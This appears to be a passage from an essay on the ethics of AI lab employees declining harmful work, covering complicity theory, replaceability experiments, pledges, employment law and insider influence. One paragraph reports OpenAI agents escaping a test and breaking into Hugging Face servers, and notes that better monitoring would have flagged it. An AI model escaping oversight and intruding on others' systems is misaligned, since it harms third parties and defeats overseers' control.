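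Glover separated this excuse from the claim that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter, which he rejected with a story about bandits. A hundred bandits come upon a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred baked beans. If each bandit takes one villager's lunch, each clearly does harm. Suppose instead that each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice what any one bandit took, but they all still go hungry. Glover's principle of divisibility is that if a hundred such acts are needed to cause a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it. The principle doesn't apply where there is a sharp threshold, as in an election, because a surplus vote has no effect on who wins.

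The principle also doesn't help when someone else would take the refuser's place. If one bandit had stayed at home and a cousin had gone instead, the villagers would have lost the same number of beans. Someone who still thinks the bandit should have stayed at home may be relying on an idea that Glover took from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn. Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. On this view, a person should not take part in a wrong even if it will go ahead without her.

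Glover saw some value in such refusals because people who act independently help to weaken social pressure and deference to the powerful. A refusal that fails to stop one project may therefore make the next refusal easier. This is still an argument from consequences, and it works only if other people find out about the refusal. Glover objected to clean hands as a principle in its own right, because a person who lets others suffer so as to stay innocent seems too attached to her own virtue. If Lena's refusal made a disaster more likely because her replacement was reckless, the fact that someone else did the work would be a poor defence.

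He therefore accepted that "it makes no difference" is sometimes a good reason, though he worried about how people would use it. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes, describes the danger that people would rationalise terrible behaviour with specious versions of the argument, and the proposed solution of keeping the idea secret from most people. Secrecy would not work at an AI lab, where every manager already knows the argument.

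Fairness might also give Lena a reason to refuse. Glover contrasted a person who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, with a person who doesn't vote, which adds to nobody's burden. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) objects that failing to do one's part can be unfair even when it costs the others nothing. Suppose Lena and eleven colleagues promise each other to refuse, but the lab finds enough people anyway, and Lena then accepts the post because refusing has become pointless. She does no further damage, but the eleven who gave up the promotion can reasonably feel that she has cheated them.

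### Parfit on harm that people do together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argued that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm. In his example, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. On Parfit's definition, an act harms someone only if that person would otherwise have been harmed less. The man would have died even if X or Y had not fired, so neither of them harms him. If an act could be wrong only through its own effects, neither gunman would have done anything wrong, which is absurd.

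Parfit limited the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here means X and Y. Without that limit, Fred Astaire would wrongly count as a murderer, because the man would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently.

Suppose fifty people work on Lena's AI project when forty would have been enough. No single person's work makes a difference, so each can say she harms nobody, although the fifty together may do a great deal of harm. Parfit's principle lets us reject that excuse, but his definition of the group no longer picks out particular people, since any eleven of the fifty could have stopped the project by leaving. He noticed the same difficulty in a rescue where five people stand on a platform that needs the weight of four, and he said his definition needed an addition.

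The idea of a group that does harm is harder to apply to Lena and the colleague waiting to replace her. Both gunmen fire, but the colleague has not done anything yet. To count him and Lena as such a group, we would have to include what he would have done if she had refused, and it seems odd to blame her for being in a group with someone who has not taken part.

Parfit later gave up the argument. In his unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he decided that we never need to appeal to what groups do, because the expected effects of each person's act are enough. If neither gunman knew about the other, each deserves blame because he had every reason to think that he was killing someone. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing. If there was no agreement and each thought that the other would probably shoot, each should still have held his fire,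 since this could not have made things worse and might have saved the man if the other had held his fire too. This reasoning fails only when each was certain that the other would shoot, and in that case Parfit looked at their motives.

Lena can rarely be that certain. If refusing had no drawbacks for her and could do no harm, even the slightest chance that enough colleagues would also refuse would be a reason to do it. But if she refuses, she may lose a promotion, or a reckless person may take charge of the experiments. Parfit said that such drawbacks turn a case into a coordination problem, in which what each person should do depends on what she can expect from the others. On his later view, then, Lena again has to estimate probabilities.

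### Taking part and contributing

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, kept the idea that Parfit abandoned. In *Complicity* (2000), he discussed the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that the city would still have burned if any one of them had been absent. Every airman took part in the bombing, though most made no difference to the outcome. Kutz held that a person is accountable for what a group does when she intentionally takes part in it, whatever difference she makes. Her accountability rests on her participatory intention, meaning her intention to do her part in something the group does together.

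Kutz's account doesn't make every airman guilty of every death. He thought the proper response to a participant depends on who is responding and on what the participant did, so a survivor may justifiably resent a navigator whom a court would not punish. His account also explains why Lena isn't excused by someone else's willingness to take her place. If she joins the project, she is the one who takes part in it, not her would-be replacement.

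Critics can object that an intention seems a weak basis for responsibility when the harm would have happened without the person's act. It is also hard to say where participation ends, since the cook at the airbase knows what the bombers are for but may think of his part as feeding people. And the account fits a single lab better than the race between labs. The staff of one company share a project, but the staff of four competing companies are trying to defeat each other's projects, so it is doubtful that they are doing anything jointly.

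*On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by the doctor Chiara Lepora and the political philosopher Robert Goodin, treats complicity as a matter of degree. In their account, a contributor's blame depends on four factors: how bad the main wrong is, how responsible she is for her own act, how much she contributed, and how far she shared the wrongdoers' purpose. Her responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily, knew that she was contributing, and knew that what she contributed to was wrong. The size of her contribution depends on how central her act was, how close it came to the wrong, and whether she could still reverse it. The first three factors multiply, so a trivial contribution to a terrible wrong may deserve little blame, but sharing the wrongdoers' purpose adds separate blame.

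Unlike Kutz, Lepora and Goodin think that complicity requires a contribution to the harm. The contribution need not have been necessary, as long as it could have been in slightly different circumstances. A replaceable person can therefore be complicit, though usually less so than someone whose contribution was necessary.

Lepora and Goodin also think that being complicit can be right. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies ran clinics and handed out food in refugee camps that the killers largely controlled, and some of the aid helped the killers regroup. Some agencies left and others stayed. In Lepora and Goodin's view, the agencies that stayed had something to answer for, but the lives they saved could still justify staying.

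### Three people at one lab

A hypothetical lab sells its model to an interior ministry, which uses it to search private messages for critics of the government and then arrests them. Mara, Tomas and Priya work at the lab and know about the arrests, and the lab could replace all three within a month.

Mara is training the version of the model that the ministry asked for, which understands slang and sarcasm. On Kutz's account she is a participant, because her part makes sense only as part of what the lab is doing for the ministry. Lepora and Goodin would also give her a high score for contribution, because her work is central and close to the arrests, and she can't take it back once the ministry has the model. She may hate the arrests, which would mean she shares less of the ministry's purpose, but that doesn't reduce her contribution. The fact that she could be replaced does little to excuse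 her, because only one colleague could do the job, and the ministry would have depended on her if that colleague had been on leave.

Tomas maintains the software that schedules computing jobs for every team, including one that designs medicines. Kutz's account doesn't settle how responsible he is, because the answer depends on what he takes himself to be doing. He does his part in running the lab that sold the model, but nothing in his work is aimed at the ministry. Lepora and Goodin's account is more definite, and on it his contribution is real but distant and small. His contribution would be larger if most of the lab's computing went to the ministry, or if he stayed up all night to rescue Mara's training run.

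Priya is a safety researcher who reduces how often the model invents facts. Her work protects people whom the ministry might otherwise arrest over a message they never wrote, but it also makes the model better at finding real critics. The sales team showed her results to the ministry. If she wrote up her results for that meeting, she took part in the sale, in Kutz's sense. If she published them and the sales team picked them up, she may have taken part only in the research.

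If the ministry would not have signed without Priya's figures, Lepora and Goodin would have to say that she contributed more than Tomas and possibly more than Mara, even though she shares almost none of the ministry's purpose. If safety staff also lend a lab legitimacy, that would add to her contribution. She could still defend herself as the aid agencies did, by pointing to the innocent people she has protected, but she would need some idea of how many she has protected and how many critics the police caught because the model had improved.

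Lena's own project is harder to assess because nobody has been hurt and perhaps nobody will be. The possible wrong is that her lab exposes other people to a serious danger without their consent. If she is unsure whether the danger is serious, she is also unsure whether there is any wrong for her to be complicit in. She can use the work of Kutz, Lepora and Goodin to understand how she is connected to what the lab does, but she needs evidence about the oversight of the experiments to judge whether the lab is being reckless.

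### What people do when someone else will do it

Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses, later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) quote him in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* and test how far such reasoning changes what people do. They showed 252 people in Bonn, mainly students, a video of how the mice in the experiment would die, then gave them a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and if any member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. Anyone who took the €10 kept it whatever the others did. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, but participants learned this only afterwards.

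A second experiment replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. A person deciding alone could keep €10 or give the charity €15. In groups, the charity received €120 only if all eight members gave up their €10. Some groups chose simultaneously and others in turn, knowing what earlier members had done. The experimenters then repeated the choice without warning.

| Choice | Participants | Took the money | Took it in the repeat | Result in the groups |
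|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mouse, alone | 124 | 46.0% | no repeat | no groups |
| Eight mice, group of eight | 128 | 58.6% | no repeat | every mouse died |
| Donation, alone | 121 | 39.7% | almost unchanged | no groups |
| Donation, group choosing simultaneously | 120 | 58.3% | 70.8% | no group donated |
| Donation, group choosing in turn | 240 | 72.1% | 86.3% | 2 of 30 groups donated |

The difference between the two mouse conditions only just passes the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.04), but the charity experiment shows a larger one (p = 0.004). A simple model explains why groups behave worse. Let c be the moral cost that a person attaches to the deaths, measured in units of what €10 is worth to her, and let p be her chance of being pivotal, which here means that all seven others refuse. Taking the money is worth 1 − c to her. Refusing is worth −(1 − p)c, because the mice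 may die anyway. So she takes the money when

c ≤ 1/p.

Someone with a moral cost of 4 would refuse the money if she were deciding alone, since her chance of being pivotal (p) would be 1. In a group, she takes the money once she thinks p is a quarter or less. Taking it makes everyone else less likely to be pivotal, which can lead people with even higher moral costs to take the money too.

The participants' answers fit this model. Those who thought they were less likely to be pivotal took the money more often, although this is a correlation and some may have adjusted their beliefs to suit their choice. Falk and colleagues checked for this in the charity experiment by asking uninvolved observers to estimate the participants' chance of being pivotal. The observers' estimates were about as high as the participants' own, and both were far too high. So the participants were not exaggerating their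 powerlessness to excuse themselves, at least when only €10 was at stake. In the mouse experiment, 17.9% of those who were certain that their choice would change nothing still refused the money.

Bartling and Özdemir (2017), in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, found that the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" doesn't work everywhere. They compared how people behaved when another participant could take a selfish action they had declined with how they behaved when nobody else could. Having a possible replacement made people more selfish when no social norm classed the action as immoral, but the study found no such effect when a norm did. Failing to detect an effect doesn't prove that norms block the excuse completely.

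It may not conflict with the mouse experiment, even though most people would say that killing for money is wrong. Nearly half of the participants killed a mouse when deciding alone, which suggests that not all of them recognised a norm against it. Norms may also weaken as people use the excuse. In a preregistered study of selfish consumption, Danzer and Holzmann found that replacement excuses changed participants' beliefs about how common and how socially acceptable selfish consumption was.

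If the same pattern holds at AI companies, "someone else will do it" should persuade fewer researchers where colleagues already condemn the work, as many at Google condemned Project Maven, than where the work is ordinary and admired, as most capabilities research is. This is a guess from experiments in which the stakes were small and no one's career was at risk. But it suggests that researchers who openly call a project wrong may make the excuse less tempting to their colleagues, even when their own refusals don't delay the project.

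These findings cannot show whether the excuse is a good one. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, found that people hold someone more responsible for an outcome when that person would have been harder to replace. A consequentialist can accept this judgment as common sense, while a follower of Kutz can see it as a common mistake. In the charity groups that chose simultaneously, at least two of the eight members always kept the money, so each member who kept it could truthfully say that her own choice had cost the children nothing, even though together these members had cost the children €120. Parfit (1984) and Kutz would say that each of them had done wrong, while a strict consequentialist would first ask what each had reason to expect from the others.

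## Declining particular work while keeping the job

Lena may decide not to run the experiments but still want to stay at the lab. This counts as selective refusal only if she tells the person who assigns her work that she won't run them. Resigning would also end her work on projects she thinks are good. If she only asks for a transfer, her manager decides, and if he says no, she still has to choose between doing the work and refusing it. Nobody is likely to see the request as a moral objection, since people change teams for many reasons.

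Accepting the work and secretly doing it badly is deception, not selective refusal. The idea came up in 2026, when some critics of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement suggested that its staff should stay but stop doing good work. The critics' defenders pointed out that employees agree to do certain work for pay, and that few people try to maximise their employer's profits. That may justify going home at five, but it doesn't justify taking on an experiment and spoiling it, because colleagues will rely on the result. If Lena quietly broke an evaluation, the people reading the weekly summary would have even less chance of noticing a dangerous fault. Schindler's deception is easier to defend because he couldn't have kept protecting his workers if he had refused openly, whereas Lena can say no.

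The research strikes being discussed at DeepMind are a borderline case, because staff would do enough other work to avoid detection. Google might know that a strike was happening but not who had joined it.

### What an open refuser owes her colleagues

Medicine has detailed rules on conscientious objection. In Great Britain, the Abortion Act 1967 lets staff decline to take part in an abortion unless it is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, expects objectors to be open with employers and colleagues and to look for arrangements that don't overburden them. Objectors must also make sure a patient knows she can see another doctor and has enough information to do so.

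Similar duties seem reasonable at a lab. Lena should speak up before her team builds its schedule around her, and give reasons specific enough for her manager to act on. If she says she would join once a person reviewed every training run, he can consider changing the project, which he couldn't do if she said only that she was uncomfortable. Her colleagues may have to take on extra work, so she should offer to do some of theirs, including the dull parts. That would also make it harder to think she was just avoiding a task she disliked.

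The handover is more difficult. Some doctors who object to abortion also object to referring patients elsewhere, since a referral helps bring the abortion about. The usual answer is that the patient needs care and may not find it alone. A lab has no comparable need, so Lena probably owes it less help. She should return code, notes and passwords, and warn her successor about any faults she knows of, because hiding them could make the project more dangerous. But she needn't recruit or train a replacement. In the earlier formula, a well-trained replacement would have a higher q, so her refusal would avert less harm.

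Lena also has to decide how far her refusal extends. Two Glasgow midwives who supervised a labour ward claimed the right to refuse to delegate, supervise or support work on abortions. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the Act protects only people who take a hands-on part. Lena could draw a similar line, declining to run the experiments but still maintaining software that the whole lab uses. If she refused everything that helped the project, and the project became the centre of the lab's research, she might be unable to keep her job.

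### A pledge not to work on capabilities

An employee who decides project by project which work to decline has to make each decision under pressure from a manager who wants them to agree. In August 2026 Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, proposed that safety staff at AI companies decide in advance by signing a pledge. Its first term is "i will not work on capabilities". The signer also promises to consider whether each project does more good than harm, even if the company calls it safety work, and to take on only those that do. The signer acknowledges that capabilities work, or "fake safety", may be an easier way to win promotion and respect, and promises to resist those incentives. Gao later added a promise to keep in touch with people outside the frontier labs whose views on safety the signer respects, so that they can criticise the signer's ideas.

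Gao had never formally taken such a pledge, but said he had kept to roughly these limits throughout his five years at OpenAI, despite many opportunities to break them. The limits ruled out directly improving reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training assistants to be "helpful, honest and harmless", and working on the model spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. His case shows that a researcher can decline such work for years and keep the job, at least if the job is in safety. OpenAI went on improving its training methods without him, so his case doesn't show that declining the work slowed the company down.

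A rule made in advance is most useful when each new project is only slightly worse than the last. *What just happened?* describes how the boundary between alignment and capabilities research gradually eroded in this way. The essay blames a community that was too afraid of criticising powerful people, and too charitable about their motives, to establish openly who was deceiving themselves or others. Gao's fourth term partly addresses this, because outside critics don't depend on the lab for their pay. But nobody would enforce the pledge, and sceptics replied that people make such promises lightly and find excuses when keeping them requires sacrifice.

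Others thought the pledge was too weak. They argued that safety staff would do better to quit, because whatever they work on helps a lab build more capable systems. The more common complaint was that nobody can comply with the pledge's first term, because the same research often improves both safety and capabilities.

### RLHF and the line between safety and capabilities

RLHF is the standard test case. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores s_A and s_B, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is

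1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point gives A a 73 per cent chance. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Safety researchers wanted a way to teach goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed that about 900 human comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022, OpenAI researchers applied the method to GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. The safety technique did more to make the model useful than making it a hundred times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in the same way and released it that November.

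Gao's critics argue that a model that ignores its instructions is both dangerous and hard to sell, so any method that fixes the fault will also make a better product. They also think that alignment depends on the details of real systems, so researchers who avoid everything that might improve those systems will have little influence on whether they are safe. And because contributions to capabilities are usually easier to see than contributions to safety, a researcher trying to avoid a small harm may give up a much larger safety benefit.

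Gao can answer that his work on RLHF was about how it fails. If developers train a language model too hard against the reward model, the language model starts to produce answers that score well but that people don't want. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. In 2022, Gao and two colleagues measured how the gap between the score and true quality grows with more training. He distinguishes studying this failure from making RLHF better. The distinction is real, but studying the failure can also improve RLHF, because an engineer who knows when the answers start to get worse can stop training just before that point and ship a better model.

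Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, makes a different argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back a system until someone solves it. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward, much as capabilities work does, and leaves less time for the problems that leaders don't yet recognise. RLHF is a good example, since few companies would have sold a chatbot that regularly insulted its customers. On this view, researchers would do better to work on the neglected problems or make leaders notice them. The argument depends on leaders actually waiting. If a lab would release the model anyway, solving the legible problem makes the product safer without bringing the release forward.

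Some critics would drop the ban on capabilities work and have researchers choose the project that does the most good after subtracting the harm from any capabilities it adds. One critic guessed that a unit of safety progress does about 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities progress does harm. At that ratio, a project that produces one unit of safety and ten of capabilities has a net value of 20 − 10 = 10, so the researcher should accept it, although Gao's first term forbids it. If the true ratio is 5, the net value is 5 − 10 = −5, and she should refuse.

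Nobody knows the ratio, and the researcher estimating it may get a promotion if her estimate is high. This seems to me the best reason for a flat rule, even if it sometimes excludes a good project.

The pledge's second term has the same weakness as the calculation, because the signer has to judge for herself whether a project does more good than harm.

The line between capabilities and safety work is still usable for clear cases. Making training runs more efficient is capabilities work, and testing whether a finished model deceives its users mostly isn't. Lena's project, in which a model develops its own successor, is close to the first. But the disputed cases would matter a great deal if many people refused together. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge to stop advancing AI models for some months. People who came to work but worked only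 on safety projects would count as taking part, so staff at several rival labs would need to agree on what a safety project is.

### The Google engineers who refused to build an air gap

In early 2018 a group of engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature called an air gap. Cloud companies normally run different customers' work on the same machines. According to GeekWire, an air gap physically separates sensitive work from the rest, and military and intelligence customers required it. Engadget's *Google staff reportedly refused to work on government security tool* (2018) reported that without the feature, Google risked staying at the "Moderate" level of the US government's security ratings, while Amazon and Microsoft had "High" ratings that made them eligible for more contracts.

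Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), which drew on current and former employees, describes engineers who did not think their employer should help the government wage war. Their refusal surprised their superiors. One source said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, postponed the feature in response. Another said that the group got the feature's scope reduced. Colleagues called the engineers the "Group of Nine" and treated them as heroes. In the version that Gulf Times carried, employees called the boycott a catalyst for the larger protests against Project Maven.

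The nine had several advantages that Lena lacks. They were influential, they refused together, and Google needed the feature to compete for the contracts. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that the work might conflict with its AI principles and that it lacked some required government certifications. The missing air gap may have contributed to the lack of certifications, though Google did not say so.

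The effect didn't last. When Google pursued another large Pentagon cloud contract in 2021, Michael Brown, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said Google's managers had been "caught flat-footed" by the earlier protests. Fortune (2021) took him to be suggesting that they were now better prepared. Google won a share of that $9 billion contract and now sells an air-gapped version of its cloud. The Next Web reported that by 2026 Google had supplied Gemini to three million Pentagon personnel. Employees who opposed classified work that year argued that Google could not monitor how anyone used its AI on an air-gapped network. The 2018 refusal seems to have delayed Google's Pentagon work by a few years, during which the Pentagon could still buy from Amazon and Microsoft.

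### Meta's draft and the right to say no

Meta conceded to a much larger group in 2026, for different reasons. In May it began moving 7,000 workers into AI jobs, the same week as planned layoffs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). About 6,500 engineers and product managers went to a new Applied AI unit to write coding puzzles and other problems that Meta's models could not yet solve. Most learned of the move, which they called "the draft", from a surprise email and could either join the unit or leave the company.

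*Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) described complaints about skilled engineers having to label data, and even Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". Mark Zuckerberg admitted mistakes in the shift in a June memo, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift* (2026). About six weeks after the transfers began, Meta told staff that it would "defer to each individual's choice" about helping with the work, a reversal reported by The State of AI, which credited Business Insider with first obtaining the memo. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reported that by September the company was asking some engineers in a key AI division whether they would like to lead teams again.

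Writing training problems for a model is capabilities work, so Meta in effect let thousands of people decline capabilities work without giving a reason. Meta did not have to concede that the work was harmful, and it could still fill the unit with volunteers. A company may find it easier to excuse someone who is bored than someone who says the project endangers the public, because other people may start to ask whether the objector is right.

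In May 2026, Fortune reported that DeepMind's British staff were asking for an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds, along with an independent ethics body. With such a right, a researcher could refuse without being as hard to replace as the nine at Google. In a vote among DeepMind members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU), 98 per cent supported unionising, according to Middle East Eye. The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* says that DeepMind declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to continue discussions through Acas, Britain's employment conciliation service.

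### What researchers say they would do

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked AI researchers how they would respond if their own organisation took on military work. In September and October 2019 they contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent rated two of three kinds of work, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Those who opposed a kind of work then said what they would do about it.

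| Kind of military work | Average rating | Strongly opposed | Opponents who would do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | under 1% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% | 4% |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 6% | 8% |

Of the respondents who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid doing it themselves and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. Among all respondents, 31% would resign or threaten to, and 25% would speak out publicly. These figures imply that about 74% of respondents opposed the work and roughly 55% would avoid doing it, so considerably more would decline the work than would resign or threaten to.

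A 2020 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, covered only AI professionals in the United States. Zhang and colleagues note that it also found more opposition to battlefield uses than to other military work.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the current military contracts, and neither included questions about recursive self-improvement. Only 17% of the people Zhang and colleagues contacted took part, and those who did were more likely to work in universities, where few people ever receive such an assignment. Saying one would resign is also much easier than resigning. Few of Google's staff left over Project Maven, although the company's decision to drop it gave the others less reason to leave.

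### What the professional codes ask

The two main professional bodies in computing put the public's safety above an employer's wishes, but neither plainly tells its members to refuse harmful work. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) asks members in its 2018 code to avoid harm and report signs of risk. Under the code, whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do nothing. Members may also break a rule they judge unethical, but they must consider the consequences and accept responsibility. The IEEE, an association of engineers, asks members in its code to put public safety, health and welfare first and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public.

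An older code for software engineers, which the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society adopted in the late 1990s, comes closer to a right of refusal. Under this code, engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe. Managers should not ask an engineer to do anything inconsistent with the code, or punish anyone for raising ethical concerns about a project.

These codes have little force at an AI lab. The ACM can expel a member, but nobody needs to belong to it, or to hold a licence, to train a language model. Lena therefore can't tell her manager, as a doctor could, that following an order might end her career, but she can cite the codes as evidence that her objection isn't just personal taste.

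### How far the law protects a refusal

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason. Courts in most states make an exception for a person who refuses to break the law. California, where several leading labs are based, also forbids employers by statute to retaliate against someone who refuses to do something that would violate a law or regulation. These protections may not help Lena, because a dangerous project can be legal.

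Grace Pierce, a doctor at the drug company Ortho, refused to work on a medicine for infants and elderly people because it contained a large amount of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. Ortho took her off the project, and she resigned and sued. In 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a professional code might sometimes protect an employee who refuses, but it ruled against Pierce because the company had not yet started testing the drug on people and the judges saw her objection as one side of a medical controversy. A court could easily take the same view of a researcher who thinks an AI experiment has too little oversight.

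Federal law also requires employers to accommodate religious beliefs unless that would impose a substantial burden on the business, a standard the US Supreme Court set in 2023. The rule can cover moral convictions held as strongly as religious faith, but not ordinary political opinions. Staff who act together have some protection when they protest their working conditions. They can lose it if they stay at work on full pay and refuse only some of their tasks, which American labour law treats as a partial strike. Walking out altogether can therefore be legally safer than refusing only some tasks.

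British employees have to follow lawful and reasonable instructions, but an employer needs a fair reason and procedure to dismiss someone with two years' service. That qualifying period is due to fall to six months in January 2027. The Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, and a tribunal has accepted that a belief in man-made climate change can qualify. The belief has to be more than an opinion based on current information. A conviction that nobody should gamble with other people's lives might meet that test more easily than a forecast that a particular model will escape control.

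Even a protected belief doesn't guarantee a right to refuse. Lillian Ladele, a registrar in London, declined on religious grounds to conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples, and the Court of Appeal held in 2009 that her council could require her to conduct them. British law gives stronger protection to employees who take appropriate steps to protect themselves or others from a danger they reasonably believe is serious and imminent. In 1999 an appeal tribunal held that this could cover a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, because the "others" in danger could be members of the public. Lena would find it harder to show that a research project with a year left was an imminent danger.

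## The argument for staying to influence the lab

Lena might also stay at the lab because she hopes to change it. Many safety researchers give this reason for working at AI companies they think are dangerous, and it can seem to justify a great deal, including work they would otherwise refuse. The argument runs:

1. People inside a lab know more about its plans than outsiders do, and its leaders listen to them more.
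2. If worried researchers leave, the lab replaces them with people who worry less.
3. Staying doesn't distort a researcher's judgement or give the lab a reputation for safety that it hasn't earned.
4. The harm she prevents through her influence is greater than the harm she does through her work.
5. So she should stay.

Evidence for one of these premises does little to support the others. For example, a lab's leaders may listen closely to a researcher because she has slowly come to agree with them.

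### Whether insiders know more and are heard more

Lena knows that people will read only a weekly summary of the experiments, which an outside critic would probably learn only after something had gone wrong. Two OpenAI employees had a similar advantage before July 2026, when a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Months earlier, they had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from House Democrats, which said the executives had defended quick testing as necessary to keep releases on schedule. When OpenAI later replayed the breach with new monitors, the monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The two employees knew about a serious weakness that the company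 could probably have fixed, but knowing about it wasn't enough to make their managers act.

Other researchers have had more success. Staff told Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. But people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a political backlash and to safety incidents, so the researchers may not deserve all the credit. Some of them are also among the world's most sought-after scientists, and researchers whom a lab could easily replace can't expect it to listen to them as closely.

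### Hassabis, Turner and a seat at the table

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and sold it to Google in 2014 on the promise that its technology would never serve military purposes. He later tried to give DeepMind a separate legal structure with a partly independent board, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused. *Why I left Google DeepMind* reproduces passages from the book *The Infinity Machine* in which Hassabis explained what he concluded from this.

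Hassabis had wanted an arrangement that would keep AI safe without anyone having to trust Google, but he found it very hard to design one. He said a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the ...". He also thought that people who write fixed rules years in advance will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. So he focused on earning trust within Google. Someone who takes part in the discussion when a safety question comes up can help decide it, and colleagues who have already succeeded with that person have a reason to listen. Hassabis described the change as growing up, from idealist to realist.

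OpenAI's history gives his view some support. Its board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

Turner replied that someone with a seat at the table faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and worse incentives. Such a person owns shares, has friends among his colleagues, and sees himself as part of the company. Turner also noted that Hassabis came to prefer trust only after failing to get the structure he wanted. He argued that if the seat were worth what Hassabis claimed, it should have produced more than a Pentagon contract with no binding concession to the staff who objected. He allowed that Hassabis might have averted something worse, but thought Google's terms were already close to the worst he could imagine. A commentator, in *demis hassabis on the new coming age*, called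 the story a "cautionary tale".

It is reasonable to ask insiders for visible results, because otherwise they can defend any outcome by saying it would have been worse without them. But one contract is little evidence. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. Turner acknowledged that this review had real power. So people inside Google could still stop some projects, whether or not Hassabis was one of them.

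Readers who discussed Turner's essay on LessWrong disagreed about formal safeguards too. One credited Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms to its legal structure, which he said gave the final say to a small group of independent trustees. Another doubted that such a flimsy structure would have been enough by itself. If the second reader is right, the character of a company's leaders matters more than its rules, as Hassabis thought. But then staff and the public have to guess which leaders will stand firm, and Turner had guessed wrong about several people he respected.

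Trust in a particular person also lasts only while that person is in charge. In August 2026, just over three months after news of the contract broke, Hassabis handed over the daily running of DeepMind. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that he wanted time to focus on the big picture and to help influence what is to come. Jeff Dean, the Google chief scientist who had publicly backed Anthropic against the Pentagon, left the company at about the same time. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that some DeepMind staff thought the changes further weakened their once-independent unit. A binding contract clause would have stayed in force under a new head, who doesn't inherit the trust Hassabis built with Google's executives.

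### Saving influence for a larger issue

An insider who keeps quiet about one decision may say she is saving her influence for a bigger one. If she fights over every contract, her managers may have stopped listening by the time the lab is about to release a model that could escape control. One of Turner's readers defended Hassabis and Dean in a similar way, suggesting as the most charitable explanation that perhaps they believed they had to do whatever it took to keep leading in AI and didn't have time to persuade Turner of it.

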